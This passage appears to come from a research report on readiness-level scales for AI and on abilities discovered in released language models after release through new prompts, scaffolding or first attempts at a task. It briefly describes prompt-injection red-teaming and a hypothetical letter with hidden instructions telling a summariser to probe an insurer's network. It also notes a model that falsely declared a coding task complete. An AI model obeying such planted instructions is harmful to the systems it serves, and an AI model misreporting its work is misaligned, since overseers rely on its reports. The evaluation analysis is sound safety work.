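If the description omits a point, the cap stays at 9. This is sensible for an automatic reader, because language models tend to report faults that aren't there when a text omits something. But a description can't include an ability that nobody has found. Even if the insurer added the September discovery to its description, the level would still be 6, because none of the caps concerns abilities outside the intended use.

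Vasquez and colleagues hold that "maturity is not inherited", so a project that builds on a pretrained model gets no credit for that model's record elsewhere. The programmer therefore can't adopt the insurer's readiness level. This is right for reliability, but a project does inherit the abilities in the model's weights, including those that nobody has tested.

The other rule is that a broad claim needs broad evidence. If a company calls its model an assistant for any kind of written work but can show only the insurer's results, its level will be low. The insurer, which claims only to summarise letters, can score high with the same results. This keeps people from reading a narrow success as a rating of the whole model. It also means that the company can raise its level by describing the model more narrowly, without changing what customers can do with it.

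#### The test on ten theses

Vasquez and colleagues built a classifier, RAIL, to apply the scale. In RAIL, one language-model agent judges the evidence while six others each look for one type of weakness, without seeing one another's answers. Ordinary code takes the minimum, and a final agent may lower the result but never raise it. They compared this with a single pass, in which a model reads the rules and the description and then assigns a level. All four set-ups used the same open-weight model, Qwen3 32B, on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institute.

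| Scale | Method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original readiness levels | Single pass | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| European adaptation for AI | Single pass | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Unified AI Readiness Level | Single pass | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| Unified AI Readiness Level | RAIL | 4.5 | 3–5 |

With the European adaptation, the model rated six of the ten theses at level 7, which requires a prototype in its operational environment. One of the six had reconstructed a single object with a real camera, and the model gave it a 7 despite mentioning this limit. RAIL was usefully stricter on a thesis about detecting tomatoes. Its data-quality agent found a statement that some classes were over-represented in the validation data, and capped the level at 4. The single pass had missed that statement and given 5.

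No experts had rated the theses, so there are no reference ratings to check these results against. The paper argues that 6.2 must be too high because student projects rarely come close to deployment. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that 4.5 is better than 4.7. The averages also hide disagreement between the scales. The original levels and the unified scale both average 4.7 in a single pass, yet they agree on only three of the ten theses. The paper claims to show how the set-ups differ and makes no claim about accuracy. The theses are on robotics and applied computer vision, so the test doesn't show how the scale would handle a general-purpose language model.

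### Rating the prompt instead of the model

If the same weights can be ready for one job and untested for another, one could rate the instructions instead of the model. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (Guinard, 2026) defines nine levels for a "prompt asset", a versioned package that contains the prompt, the model and settings it runs with, rules for using tools, the tests and their results, and a record of who approved it. The package is close to what this report calls a configuration, but its rating does not cover the model it names.

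At level 1, the prompt writer defines the task and checks that the model can do it at all. Level 4 requires a test on examples with known answers. At level 6, the prompt must work despite typing errors and ambiguous input, and must either work on several models or be tailored to one. Level 7 covers security, and level 9 is monitored use at scale.

Guinard scores a prompt from 0 to 100 in five areas. To reach a level, the prompt needs a high enough weighted total and a minimum score in every area. In an illustrative example, a prompt scores 78 for reliability, 83 for robustness to varied wording, 62 for compliance and safety, 70 for record-keeping and 55 for efficiency, with a weighted total of 68. Level 4 requires a total of 65 and minimums, in the same order, of 60, 60, 60, 50 and 40, so the prompt passes. If its compliance and safety score fell to 58, it would fail, however well it did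 in the other areas. Guinard reports no trial on real prompts and does not settle what the thresholds should be in different fields.

The approach has an advantage for language models, because the insurer's prompt and the programmer's would get separate levels from the start. But each level describes a single method, whereas the elicitation gap depends on every method people have tried. Nobody can rate a prompt before someone has written it. A new model version is also a problem for the insurer's prompt, which was tested on the old one. Guinard lists "evolving models" among the open questions and recommends using the levels alongside broader risk management methods.

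### Steps that come close to a search for other abilities

Lavin and colleagues define a discovery switchback as a response to finding something the system needs and lacks, so it does not fit what happened in September. Their risk calculation has a similar limit, since the team multiplies the probability of failing each requirement by the value of the component on a scale from 1 to 10. Finding security flaws was never a requirement of the summariser, so the calculation leaves it out, and the danger lies in the model succeeding at it. The ethics review at level 4 is broader, since the team has to consider any harm the model might cause, but it is based on the abilities that are already known.

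Browne and Bailey's alignment gate involves more active searching. Experts red-team the system, running it through many scenarios to see whether it ever produces a forbidden action or recommendation, and a single one fails it. Red-teaming can reveal behaviour that no customer asked for. But the gate only catches behaviour that someone has already forbidden, and it tests what the system does in those scenarios, which may be much less than it could do with better tools. A model that could find security flaws would pass if it never tried to while summarising intelligence reports.

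Guinard's level 7 also includes red-teaming, in which testers hide instructions in text the model reads (prompt injection) or look for wording that gets around its refusals. A successful attack might well reveal an unknown ability, but the testers are trying to make one prompt safer, so they have no reason to give the model a code editor and fifty attempts.

The prototype Agentic Product Maturity Ladder from MLCommons (2025), a consortium of companies and researchers that develops benchmarks, comes closest to checking a system beyond its stated use. It rates an agent on one task at a time, such as booking flights, and the agent climbs by meeting reliability thresholds. Testers first ask whether the agent can do the task, then whether it will stay within its supported tasks, which MLCommons calls "Bounded". The second question requires giving a booking agent requests unrelated to flights.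 However, the result applies only to the booking agent. If its instructions make it refuse to inspect software, it is bounded, but a programmer who buys access to the same model without those instructions may get no refusal.

Naik and colleagues say that they don't measure the ability of the underlying model. Some of the 40 safeguards on their list would still limit the damage from an ability that nobody foresaw. For example, the agent runs generated code in an isolated environment, cannot contact arbitrary web addresses, and waits for a person's approval before it does anything with serious effects. An assessor can check all this without knowing what the model might turn out to do. But these safeguards are built into one agent, and the programmer in September wrote a different one.

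So testers sometimes test for more than the requirements cover, but they always test one product in roughly the form its makers intended. None of these proposals requires a dangerous-capability evaluation of the underlying model for any level.

### The case for rating only the stated use

A good defence of these scales is that a scale for a stated use need not list every other use. The insurer wants to know whether it can depend on the summaries. If the system's level fell whenever someone outside the company found that the same model could do something new, the level would not help the insurer decide. And no language model could ever reach level 9 on a scale that required a complete list of uses.

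In *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a July 2026 review, two reviewers independently rated studies on readiness levels adapted for machine learning. For example, a method tested on old patient data got level 4, and one in a pilot got level 7. When a study gave too little detail to choose between neighbouring levels, they assigned the lower one. A neurologist can use these ratings as a cautious estimate of how close a method is to routine use, without needing a list of everything else the software can do.

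Lavin and colleagues compare their scale to "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot" and expect teams to use it with other methods. On this view, searching for dangerous abilities is a separate job, which the model's developer is better placed to do than the insurer. The defence works as long as everybody reads the level as applying to the stated use, but it fails if the developer advertises level 9 for the model itself, or if an official takes the insurer's 9 as evidence that the model is safe to release.

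The model's other abilities can also matter to the insurer directly. Suppose the insurer lets the summariser open attachments and run small programs to read them, and a fraudster sends a letter with hidden instructions to look for weaknesses in the insurer's network. The stated use is still to summarise letters, but the model's ability to find security flaws has become a risk to the insurer's own computers. Lavin and colleagues' rule would require new integration tests, because the insurer has added a component. Whether those tests covered the attack would depend on whether anyone on the team knew or suspected that the model could find such flaws.

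## How experts assign levels and how their ratings of language models held up

On any scale, people have to weigh the evidence and agree on a level. Researchers have asked engineers what goes wrong when they do this for hardware. The European Commission published expert ratings of AI in 2020 and 2022, early enough to compare with what people later got language models to do.

### What engineers find difficult about the scale

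Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, interviewed 19 people at NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google. All of them worked on hardware, including those at Google, who were managers in consumer electronics. The researchers used the interviews and company guidelines to list 15 difficulties with readiness levels.

One of these is about changed and reused systems. Most guidance assumes that engineers are building something new, but companies usually adjust a system that already works. The heritage rule in NASA's handbook covers this case but is apparently less settled in practice, since an interviewee at NASA said the agency was still considering whether a level 9 vehicle should drop to a lower level when someone swaps in a less mature part.

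A BP manager described how rating a whole system by its lowest-rated part can mislead. Some new valves were at level 3 because nobody had tested them under the sea, and this put the entire blowout preventer (the device that seals an oil well in an emergency) at level 3. A few tests in a pressure chamber would quickly have moved the valves to level 5.

The level a technology receives also depends on who assigns it. A manager at John Deere said that whoever favours a technology will "interpret the TRL higher than everybody else". At Bombardier, reviewers who had read the same definition disagreed about what it required. One asked for a physical test, while another accepted a simulation.

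In *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (2016), Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues then asked a larger group which of the 15 difficulties mattered most. They reached most respondents through an international society of systems engineers and got 167 usable responses, 61% of them from aerospace or defence. The ranking uses only the 113 people who answered every question. Each person saw 15 sets of five difficulties and picked the most and least critical in each set. Every difficulty appeared five times per person, or 565 times in all, and its score is its "most critical" picks minus its "least critical" picks.

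| Rank | Difficulty | Most critical | Least critical | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrating the parts | 237 | 30 | 207 |
| 2 | Maturity of the connections between parts | 193 | 27 | 166 |
| 3 | Changed or reused systems | 188 | 41 | 147 |
| 4 | Maturity of the system as a whole | 135 | 35 | 100 |
| 5 (tied) | Imprecise definitions of the levels | 116 | 76 | 40 |
| 9 | Subjective judgement | 123 | 106 | 17 |
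| 15 | Displaying the results | 32 | 334 | −302 |

Respondents picked changed or reused systems as the most critical difficulty a third of the time, compared with the fifth expected from random picking. The interviewers had expected this difficulty to be fairly easy to fix because NASA already had guidance on it. Respondents were divided on subjective judgement, calling it most critical only slightly more often than least critical. It ranked ninth, but that means little because Tomaschek and colleagues warn that the middle scores are too close together to rank. The method also measures only relative importance, so a low-ranked difficulty could still be serious.

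In *Technology readiness levels*, Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020) combined the two studies and concluded that users struggle most with the complexity of whole systems. None of the 15 difficulties is that a system turns out to do something nobody asked of it. Hardware users may seldom meet this problem, or may not see it as a matter for readiness levels.

Hardware levels are informative despite these difficulties. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US defence programmes. Programmes whose technologies were at level 7 or higher when system development began finished almost on time and on budget. In the others, development costs grew by 32% on average and the schedule slipped by 20 months.

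### The European Commission's method

The first report on readiness levels for AI from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, set out a method that gives each technology several levels instead of one (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020, *AI Watch*). The second edition updated the ratings and added technologies, including large language models (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022, *AI Watch*). Vasquez and colleagues later tried this European adaptation on ten theses.

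The raters first choose a technology from one of seven branches of AI and split it into levels of generality, each normally including everything in the one before. A robot that only vacuums floors is at readiness level 9 because many homes have one. A robot that also picks up objects, cleans vertical surfaces and copes with pets is much less ready. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore argue that a single readiness level for "robotic cleaning" or "machine translation" makes no sense until someone specifies how general the technology has to be.

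The raters then give each level of generality a readiness level, based on scientific papers and products on the market, without testing the systems themselves. They rate the best team or company, not the average, arguing that others quickly copy digital technology. Finally, a panel of specialists checks the ratings, and the chart shows a range where people disagree.

This way of rating takes the maximum over teams, whereas the best score *C*, defined earlier, is the maximum over elicitation methods. The two match only when some team has tried the best method and published the result, and the raters have seen it.

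Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call the panel independent, although about two-thirds of its members worked at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, as did three of the nine authors. One panel member was also an author. The researchers acknowledge that a larger group and a formal procedure for reaching consensus would make the ratings more robust.

In their description of level 9, the owner may have to withdraw a system if general use after release reveals flaws or safety problems, and raters may have to reconsider its earlier levels too. They make no similar provision for new abilities found through general use.

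### The ratings of May 2022

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues published the second edition in May 2022. The table gives its ratings for large language and multimodal models (models that also handle images, sound or other data) and for related technologies.

| Technology | Level of generality | Readiness level |
|---|---|---|
| Language and multimodal models | Many kinds of language task | High |
| | Images, sound and other non-linguistic tasks | 3–5 |
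| | Reasoning and common sense | 1–3 |
| Machine translation | Fully automatic, low quality | 9 |
| | Fully automatic, high quality, restricted subjects | 1–3 |
| | Fully automatic, high quality, any subject | 1 |
| Expert systems, which draw conclusions from stored knowledge | Broad knowledge and common sense | 1 |
| Learning by demonstration, in which a program copies a task from examples | Very few examples, any field | 2 |

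The high rating for language rests on models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, which could answer questions, summarise long texts and write computer code. On reasoning, the raters thought models mostly predicted the next small step and could not yet make high-level plans.

Several of these ratings are now out of date. When a company trains a better model, the old rating can still describe the old model accurately. An outdated rating is relevant to whether readiness levels can describe a released model only if people find, after the release, that the rated model could do more than the rating suggested, which means the rating was inaccurate from the start.

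The rating of 3 to 5 for images and sound became outdated because developers trained new models on both, which allowed chatbots to use them. GPT-3 accepts only text, so no prompt could have made it process a photograph.

### Reasoning in models already released

The reasoning rating is different. In January 2022, four months before the second edition, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that models reasoned much better when the prompt contained a few worked examples. In May, the month of the second edition, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reported that adding one sentence to the prompt raised a model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Kojima, Gu and colleagues ran their main tests in April and May on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3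 that OpenAI already sold access to. A reader of the Commission's report in May 2022 could therefore buy access to a model that was considerably better at multi-step arithmetic than its score with a plain prompt suggested.

The raters had a partial excuse, because their stated rule was to rate the best team "as per 2020". According to Kojima and colleagues, OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on data up to June 2021, so the ability appeared in a model that can't have existed in the raters' reference year. But the second edition cites many papers from 2021 and describes its subject in the present tense, so few readers would have taken the rating as a statement about 2020.

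The added sentence also didn't help with common sense, the other half of the rating. It slightly lowered the model's score on a test of common-sense questions, from 68.8% with a plain prompt to 64.6%. Since the model did better without the added sentence, the dispute about common sense is over what a test score proves. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues knew that language models did well on some common-sense tests, but cited critics who doubted that this showed real progress.

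It is also unclear how far the arithmetic results should have moved the readiness level. Level 3 requires an experimental proof of concept, which the worked-example prompts provided for arithmetic. One could argue for level 4, a demonstration in the laboratory. So the bottom of the range was too low, at least for this kind of reasoning, but the top was nearly right. A score that more than quadrupled would have raised the rating by one or two levels. Later models trained specifically to reason have gone far beyond these results, so the rating is out of date for that reason too.

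The rating for learning by demonstration has a different problem. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put learning from very few examples in any field at level 2, meaning that researchers had formulated the idea but not yet shown that it worked. Yet in their chapter on language models, they credit the recent progress mainly to the ability to carry out tasks after very few examples. The comparison isn't exact, because learning by demonstration also includes copying a person's actions from a video or a log. But GPT-3 had shown the ability on text tasks in 2020, so a released model already had it in the raters' reference year.

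The evidence for this was in the same report, under another technology, so discovering it did not require a new prompt. Sorting AI into separate technologies works for a vacuum cleaner or a translation program, but a general-purpose model can belong in several charts at once, and the raters have to remember to update all of them.

### High-quality machine translation

The translation ratings were already old in 2022, because the second edition repeats the text and levels of the 2020 edition almost word for word. It calls high-quality translation on any subject a utopia in the short or medium term, and cites literary texts as the obvious difficulty because programs could not handle metaphor or humour. But the chapter on language models lists translation among the tasks GPT-3 can do in a way "almost indistinguishable from how a human would do it".

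Evidence on specialised translation is mixed. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), from the German university FAU, covers a competition to translate English scientific texts into Turkish with the right technical terms. In one part, where systems had to correct whole translations using a glossary, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion weights beat GPT-5.2, the organisers' best baseline. However, the models still followed expert terminology much less well than human experts did.

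Scientific text is a restricted subject, so this is close to what the raters placed at levels 1 to 3. That range is too low for 2026, because teams have built complete systems and tested them on that kind of text. It is less certain whether the output counts as high quality, at least for the models in that competition, and OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.2.

This comparison has little value for the question of released models, because GPT-5.2 did not exist in 2022 and the small model succeeded after further training, which may have taught it the terms. To find out whether the ability was there all along, someone would have to test how well a model from 2022 translates with the best methods of 2026, which the competition did not do.

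The raters also never said how good a translation must be to count as high quality, and specialists still find translation quality hard to measure. WMT, the main annual machine translation competition, uses both software and people as judges. Its organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that developers may have tuned their systems with the same kind of automatic judge that produced the ranking, and said that human results would replace the automatic ranking. WMT (2026) again relies on human evaluation.

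Human judges disagree too. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares how people and language models mark errors in translations. On some tasks, the models agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, but agreement was often low and varied with the languages, the subject and the marking scheme. Two panels could therefore assign different readiness levels based on the same translations, even if neither made a mistake.

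### The case that the panel rated dependable use

The raters have a good defence because they were not trying to measure a model's best performance. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues ask whether a technology is developed enough to work in the real world as a viable product, and stress that research breakthroughs often don't lead directly to one. Even with the added sentence, text-davinci-002 got about a fifth of the arithmetic problems wrong, and about three-fifths of a harder set, so no insurer would let it calculate payments. *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels*, a 2021 journal article on the same method, makes the same distinction between a breakthrough and a usable technology.

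Other researchers were also cautious. In December 2022, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* surveyed the new prompting methods but reported that models still fell short on tasks with many steps.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also suggest that if test scores might one day determine readiness levels, the threshold should be very high, for instance 99%. Their example is a face-recognition system that is right 70% of the time. If most of its errors are on noisy pictures, it may be useless to anyone who has only noisy pictures. None of the prompting results of 2022 would have justified a high level under a 99% threshold.

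This defence works for the upper half of the scale. If a company had asked in May 2022 whether it could depend on a language model for multi-step reasoning, the right answer would have been "no" with either prompt. The defence is weaker for levels 1 to 3, where nobody expects dependable use and one convincing experiment is enough even for level 3.

The defence also doesn't justify treating a low level as evidence that the models can't reason. The raters did not test or make that claim, and they warn in their abstract that people usually underestimate what AI technologies can already do.

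## Cases of abilities found in models after release

Step-by-step prompts made a model that was already on sale much better at arithmetic. People tell similar stories about many other models, but some of these are really about a new model, or about a task that nobody had scored before. A convincing case meets five conditions:

- The developer released the model on a known date.
- The weights stayed the same, apart from any fine-tuning that is part of the new method.
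- Someone can name what changed in the method.
- There are scores on the same task before and after the change.
- Some record shows what the developer had tested.

The last condition is included because a developer may already know about an ability that is new to the public. Few cases meet all five conditions.

### Arithmetic with step-by-step prompts

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each question. This raised text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems harder than the set described earlier, from 10.4% to 40.7%. Wei and colleagues instead put eight solved problems in the prompt. The same model scored 15.6% when these showed only the answers and 46.9% when they also showed the working.

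Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra computation alone explained such gains. Before each answer, they had two Google models write a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, and the scores barely changed. Having the models write out their steps after the answer didn't help either. So the gains seem to have come from the written steps themselves.

A tester could easily have missed this ability. With the same worked examples, the score of a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, so anyone who tried the prompt on a small model first would probably have given up on it. On another task, reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers could not write a step-by-step prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that got the model to solve it perfectly.

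OpenAI had studied this ability. In 2021 its researchers published GSM8K and scored 33% on it by fine-tuning GPT-3, or 55% by adding a second model trained to recognise correct answers. With eight worked examples in the prompt, a newer version of GPT-3 scored above 33% without further training.

The added sentence is the better example of a discovery after release, because prompting with worked examples may be older than the model. Later searches for better wording improved scores much less. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a program that writes and tests prompts, and the best sentence it found raised the GSM8K score from 40.7% to 43.0%.

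### Chess in standard notation

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model, on 18 September 2023. Within days, people online found that it could play chess. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) explains that the user gives the model the beginning of a game record instead of asking for a move. The record is in PGN, the notation in which people publish chess games, and lists the players' names and ratings, followed by the moves so far. The model continues it with a likely next move. Carlini connected the model to a public chess site so that anyone with an account could play against it. It made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand moves.

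Mathieu Acher measured the ability in *Debunking the Chessboard* by playing the model against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, at reduced strength. He estimated the model's rating at about 1750 Elo, roughly that of a good club player. In 70 of 439 games, or 16%, the model wrote something other than a legal move. In 49 of those 70 games it wrote "1-0", the record of a win for White, which could be called resigning, since the model was nearly always playing Black and losing badly.

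How well the model plays depends heavily on the prompt. Acher found that it played better when given a bare game record than when instructed to play chess. Carlini took chess puzzles and replaced the moves leading to each position with legal but absurd ones that reached the same position. The model did only half as well. Carlini suggests that it continues the text instead of trying to win, so it predicts weaker moves after a record full of blunders. He adds that the odd history may also have just confused it. A tester who set up positions this way would have underestimated the model's ability by half.

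Acher didn't publish a rating for the less effective prompts, so the size of the gap is unknown. An older model, text-davinci-003, made illegal moves in 72 of 73 games, but it had different weights. The chat models of the time, including GPT-4, were also much less reliable at chess, which Acher attributes to their training for chat. Better prompts recovered some of the ability in a later chat model, GPT-4o. In experiments that Willison (2024) describes, giving the model three examples of correct answers greatly improved its play, as did having it repeat all the moves so far before adding its own.

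OpenAI may not have been surprised. Acher quotes an OpenAI employee who put the chess rating at around 1800 and said that nothing had been published, though it isn't clear which model the employee meant. According to an OpenAI paper from December 2023, quoted by Willison, GPT-4's training data included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. So people at the company had at least thought about chess when they chose the data.

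When gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was released, a review team would have had no reason to rate its chess ability. Four days later it was playing against strangers on a public site, a setting close to the operational environment of readiness level 7.

### Olympiad proofs with a checking loop

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems that require full proofs. After the 2025 contest, MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, had several models each write 32 solutions to every problem and select the best one. Human graders then marked the selected solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

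Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got five of the six problems out of each of these models. Their scaffolding works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution, under a prompt that stresses rigour over reaching an answer.
2. The model reviews its solution and improves it.
3. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as a grader and lists every error and gap.
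4. The model can check this list and remove mistaken complaints.
5. The model corrects the solution and sends it back to the grader.

The loop ends when a solution passes the grader five times, or when serious errors keep coming back. The models had no web search, code or other tools.

Much of the benefit probably came from a larger computing budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and it nearly always used them all in the first step without finishing the problem. Each further step let it use up to 32,768 more. MathArena's 32 solutions also took a lot of computing, but they were separate attempts, so the model could not build on an earlier one. Huang and Yang ran their loop "some number of times", so the two budgets cannot be compared exactly.

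MathArena later ran its own test of the method on a 2025 contest for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the loop, which would have moved it from 92nd to 3rd place among 434 human participants. This is stronger evidence than the olympiad result because outsiders ran the test, and because Huang and Yang published their code before the contest, so they could not have adjusted their prompts to its problems.

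The evidence is weakest on the developers' own tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced strong olympiad results for their own systems that summer. They evidently knew that language models could write such proofs, but the announcements don't show what they knew about the models they were selling.

### Grid puzzles two days after a release

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation behind it, ARC Prize, withholds some puzzles so it can verify scores.

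Google's Gemini 3 Pro had ARC scores by 18 November 2025 (*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)*, 2025). TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that two days later the start-up Poetiq announced a much higher score for the model with Poetiq's own scaffolding. ARC Prize (2025) verified that score. Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of the puzzles alone, at $0.81 each, and 54% with Poetiq's scaffolding, at about $31 each.

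ARC Prize calls this kind of method a refinement loop. The software has the model propose many solutions, checks them against the puzzle's solved examples, and uses the results to improve the next round. The puzzles suit such a loop well because each has examples that a program can use to check solutions.

The higher score cost 38 times as much per puzzle. However, Google's high-effort version, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 45% and cost $77 per puzzle. Two days after the release, Poetiq had scored higher than the developer for less than half the price. Google DeepMind had tested for this ability, as it was one of four leading developers that published ARC scores with their models. This case meets the five conditions better than any other from 2025 or 2026.

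Newer models soon caught up. In December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% without outside scaffolding, according to IntuitionLabs. An earlier scaffold by Jeremy Berman had scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 with Grok-4, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), and Gemini 3 Pro then beat that score on its own. On these puzzles, results with good scaffolding were an early indication of what the next model would do without it.

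Poetiq later combined its scaffolding with GPT-5.2 and reported a score of 75%, above the average human test-taker's 60%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports an objection that the approach is specific to ARC and may not transfer to real tasks. The objection limits what one can conclude about the model's other abilities, but not about its ability to solve ARC puzzles.

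Developers can overlook simple changes too. In 2026 ARC Prize moved on to ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. *When the harness decides success* (2026) cites an OpenAI post titled "How Enabling Two Settings Tripled Our Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 Benchmark".

### Software and security

In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents write scaffolding, and researchers test it by running other models inside it. In one comparison, the same model attempted the same change to a software project twice. Inside Claude Code, Anthropic's standard coding tool, it declared the work complete but failed a hidden test. Inside scaffolding written by Claude Opus 5.5, it ran the project's existing tests before finishing, and succeeded. The scaffolding added this check without giving the model any new knowledge of programming.

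This shows clearly how scaffolding can help but gives little idea of how much. Each scaffold's score is the average of 15 results (three models on five tasks), so one success adds 1/15, or about 0.067. Opus 5.5's scaffolding scored 0.036 lower than Claude Code on another type of task, so it is ahead by about 0.03 overall and would have been behind without that single success.

A security case would be the closest comparison to the programmer's discovery in September, and the nearest one comes from a model's own developer. Willison (2026) notes in a post of 1 August that Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in cryptography in summer 2026, spending $100,000 on tokens. No score from a smaller budget is available for comparison, so the effect of the larger budget is unknown. But a test that stopped after $100 would have been poor evidence of what the model could find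 with $100,000.

### Research problems and old video games

Sometimes people find an ability with almost no change in method, by giving a released model a task that nobody had tried on it. *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported a formula for an interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Many physicists had expected this interaction to be impossible. According to Harvard (2026), four physicists were stuck until GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the answer. A second OpenAI system proved it after running for 12 hours, and the physicists spent a week checking the result by hand.

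GPT-5.2 had been out since December, so a released model found the formula, but the proof came from an internal model. Nobody had scored GPT-5.2 on this problem before. It is also hard to separate the experts' contribution from the model's. GPT-5 helped the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with a proof only after he had explained, over several rounds, why its suggestions were wrong (quoted in Willison, 2025). Aaronson filled the same role as the grader in Huang and Yang's loop, but he may have had knowledge that the model lacked.

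#### The minimum-spanning-tree algorithm

A minimum spanning tree is the set of connections with the lowest total weight that joins every point in a network. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds one in linear time without making random choices, which had been an open problem for decades. Linear time means that the work grows in proportion to the size of the network. An algorithm that makes random choices had already achieved this, but the best earlier method without them was very slightly slower.

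*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes three researchers who credit their main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They ran the model at two high effort settings, which let it use more computation, and then verified and simplified the result.

This is about as strong as a demonstration can be, since the algorithm exists and works. But it doesn't measure an elicitation gap, because there is no earlier score for the same weights. GPT-6.2 Astra might have solved the problem on the day of its release if someone had asked it to. Decades of failed human attempts show how hard the problem was, but not what the model could do with a simpler prompt or a lower effort setting.

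OpenAI tries models on open problems before release. Willison reports that OpenAI used an internal version of Astra to solve ten problems, for under $2,000 each, that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. A record of the problems Astra failed to solve would be more useful here, because researchers could then try the released model on the same problems with better methods.

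#### The source code of commercial games

The website decomp.dev tracked volunteers' progress in decompiling video games, which means reconstructing a game's source code from the finished program. A moderately large game used to take a group years to decompile. On 15 October 2026, the site announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

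This case fails the test because the weights changed. It is mainly ordinary progress from one model to the next, though it looks like users finding an unexpected ability. The site's administrator credits recent models such as GPT-6-Astra, which follow complex directions better and write more natural code. McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, also points to the rise of code-focused models. Neither article gives scores for one model before and after a change of method.

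A researcher could still test whether this is a case of an ability found after release by giving a model from 2025 the tools and guidance that people use now and measuring how much of a game it reconstructs. In the strictest form of the hobby of reconstructing games' code, the new code has to compile to exactly the same program as the original, which a computer can check.

### What changed in each case

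| Case | What changed | Before | After | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, school word problems, 2022 | Prompt | 10.4% | 40.7% | Outsiders can't confirm the weights |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, chess, 2023 | Prompt | No score | About 1750 Elo | OpenAI may have known |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, university mathematics contest, 2025 | Scaffolding and computing budget | 57.7% | 94.5% | Little record of Google's own tests |
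| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | Scaffolding and computing budget | 31% | 54% | Similar puzzles probably in the training data |
| One change to a software project, 2026 | Scaffolding | Failed | Succeeded | A single comparison |
| GPT-5.2, gluon formula, 2026 | Somebody tried | No score | Correct formula | An unreleased model supplied the proof |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, spanning trees, 2026 | Somebody tried, at high effort | No score | New algorithm | No earlier attempt to compare with |

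The game reconstructions are not in the table because what changed was mostly the model.

Scaffolding and computing budget rose together in both mathematics and grid puzzles, so we can't tell from these cases which did more. Some older experiments isolate a single change. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of a tool by running the equations in a model's working through a calculator. This raised text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K only from 46.9% to 49.6%, but UL2, a much smaller Google model that often made arithmetic errors, went from 19.1% to 42.7% on an easier set of problems. Kojima and colleagues tested the effect of computing budget by having Google's PaLM, prompted with the same added sentence, answer each GSM8K question many times and taking the most common answer. This raised its score from 43.0% to 70.1%.

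Clear cases are harder to find for fine-tuning. SOAR, a method that won a prize from ARC Prize in 2025, has a model search for programs that solve the puzzles, then fine-tunes it on records of those searches. Openly available models scored up to 52% this way on ARC-AGI-1, the earlier and easier set. The method used no solutions written by people, which suggests that the models already had part of the ability. But they practised a great deal on one kind of puzzle, so they may also have learned something new.

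When an ability is found because somebody tried the task for the first time, there isn't really an elicitation gap to measure, because no method had been tested on that task. These cases are the most like the programmer's discovery in September. They are also the hardest for a developer to anticipate, since better prompts and more computing power don't help if nobody thinks of the task.

### Silent updates and weak starting scores

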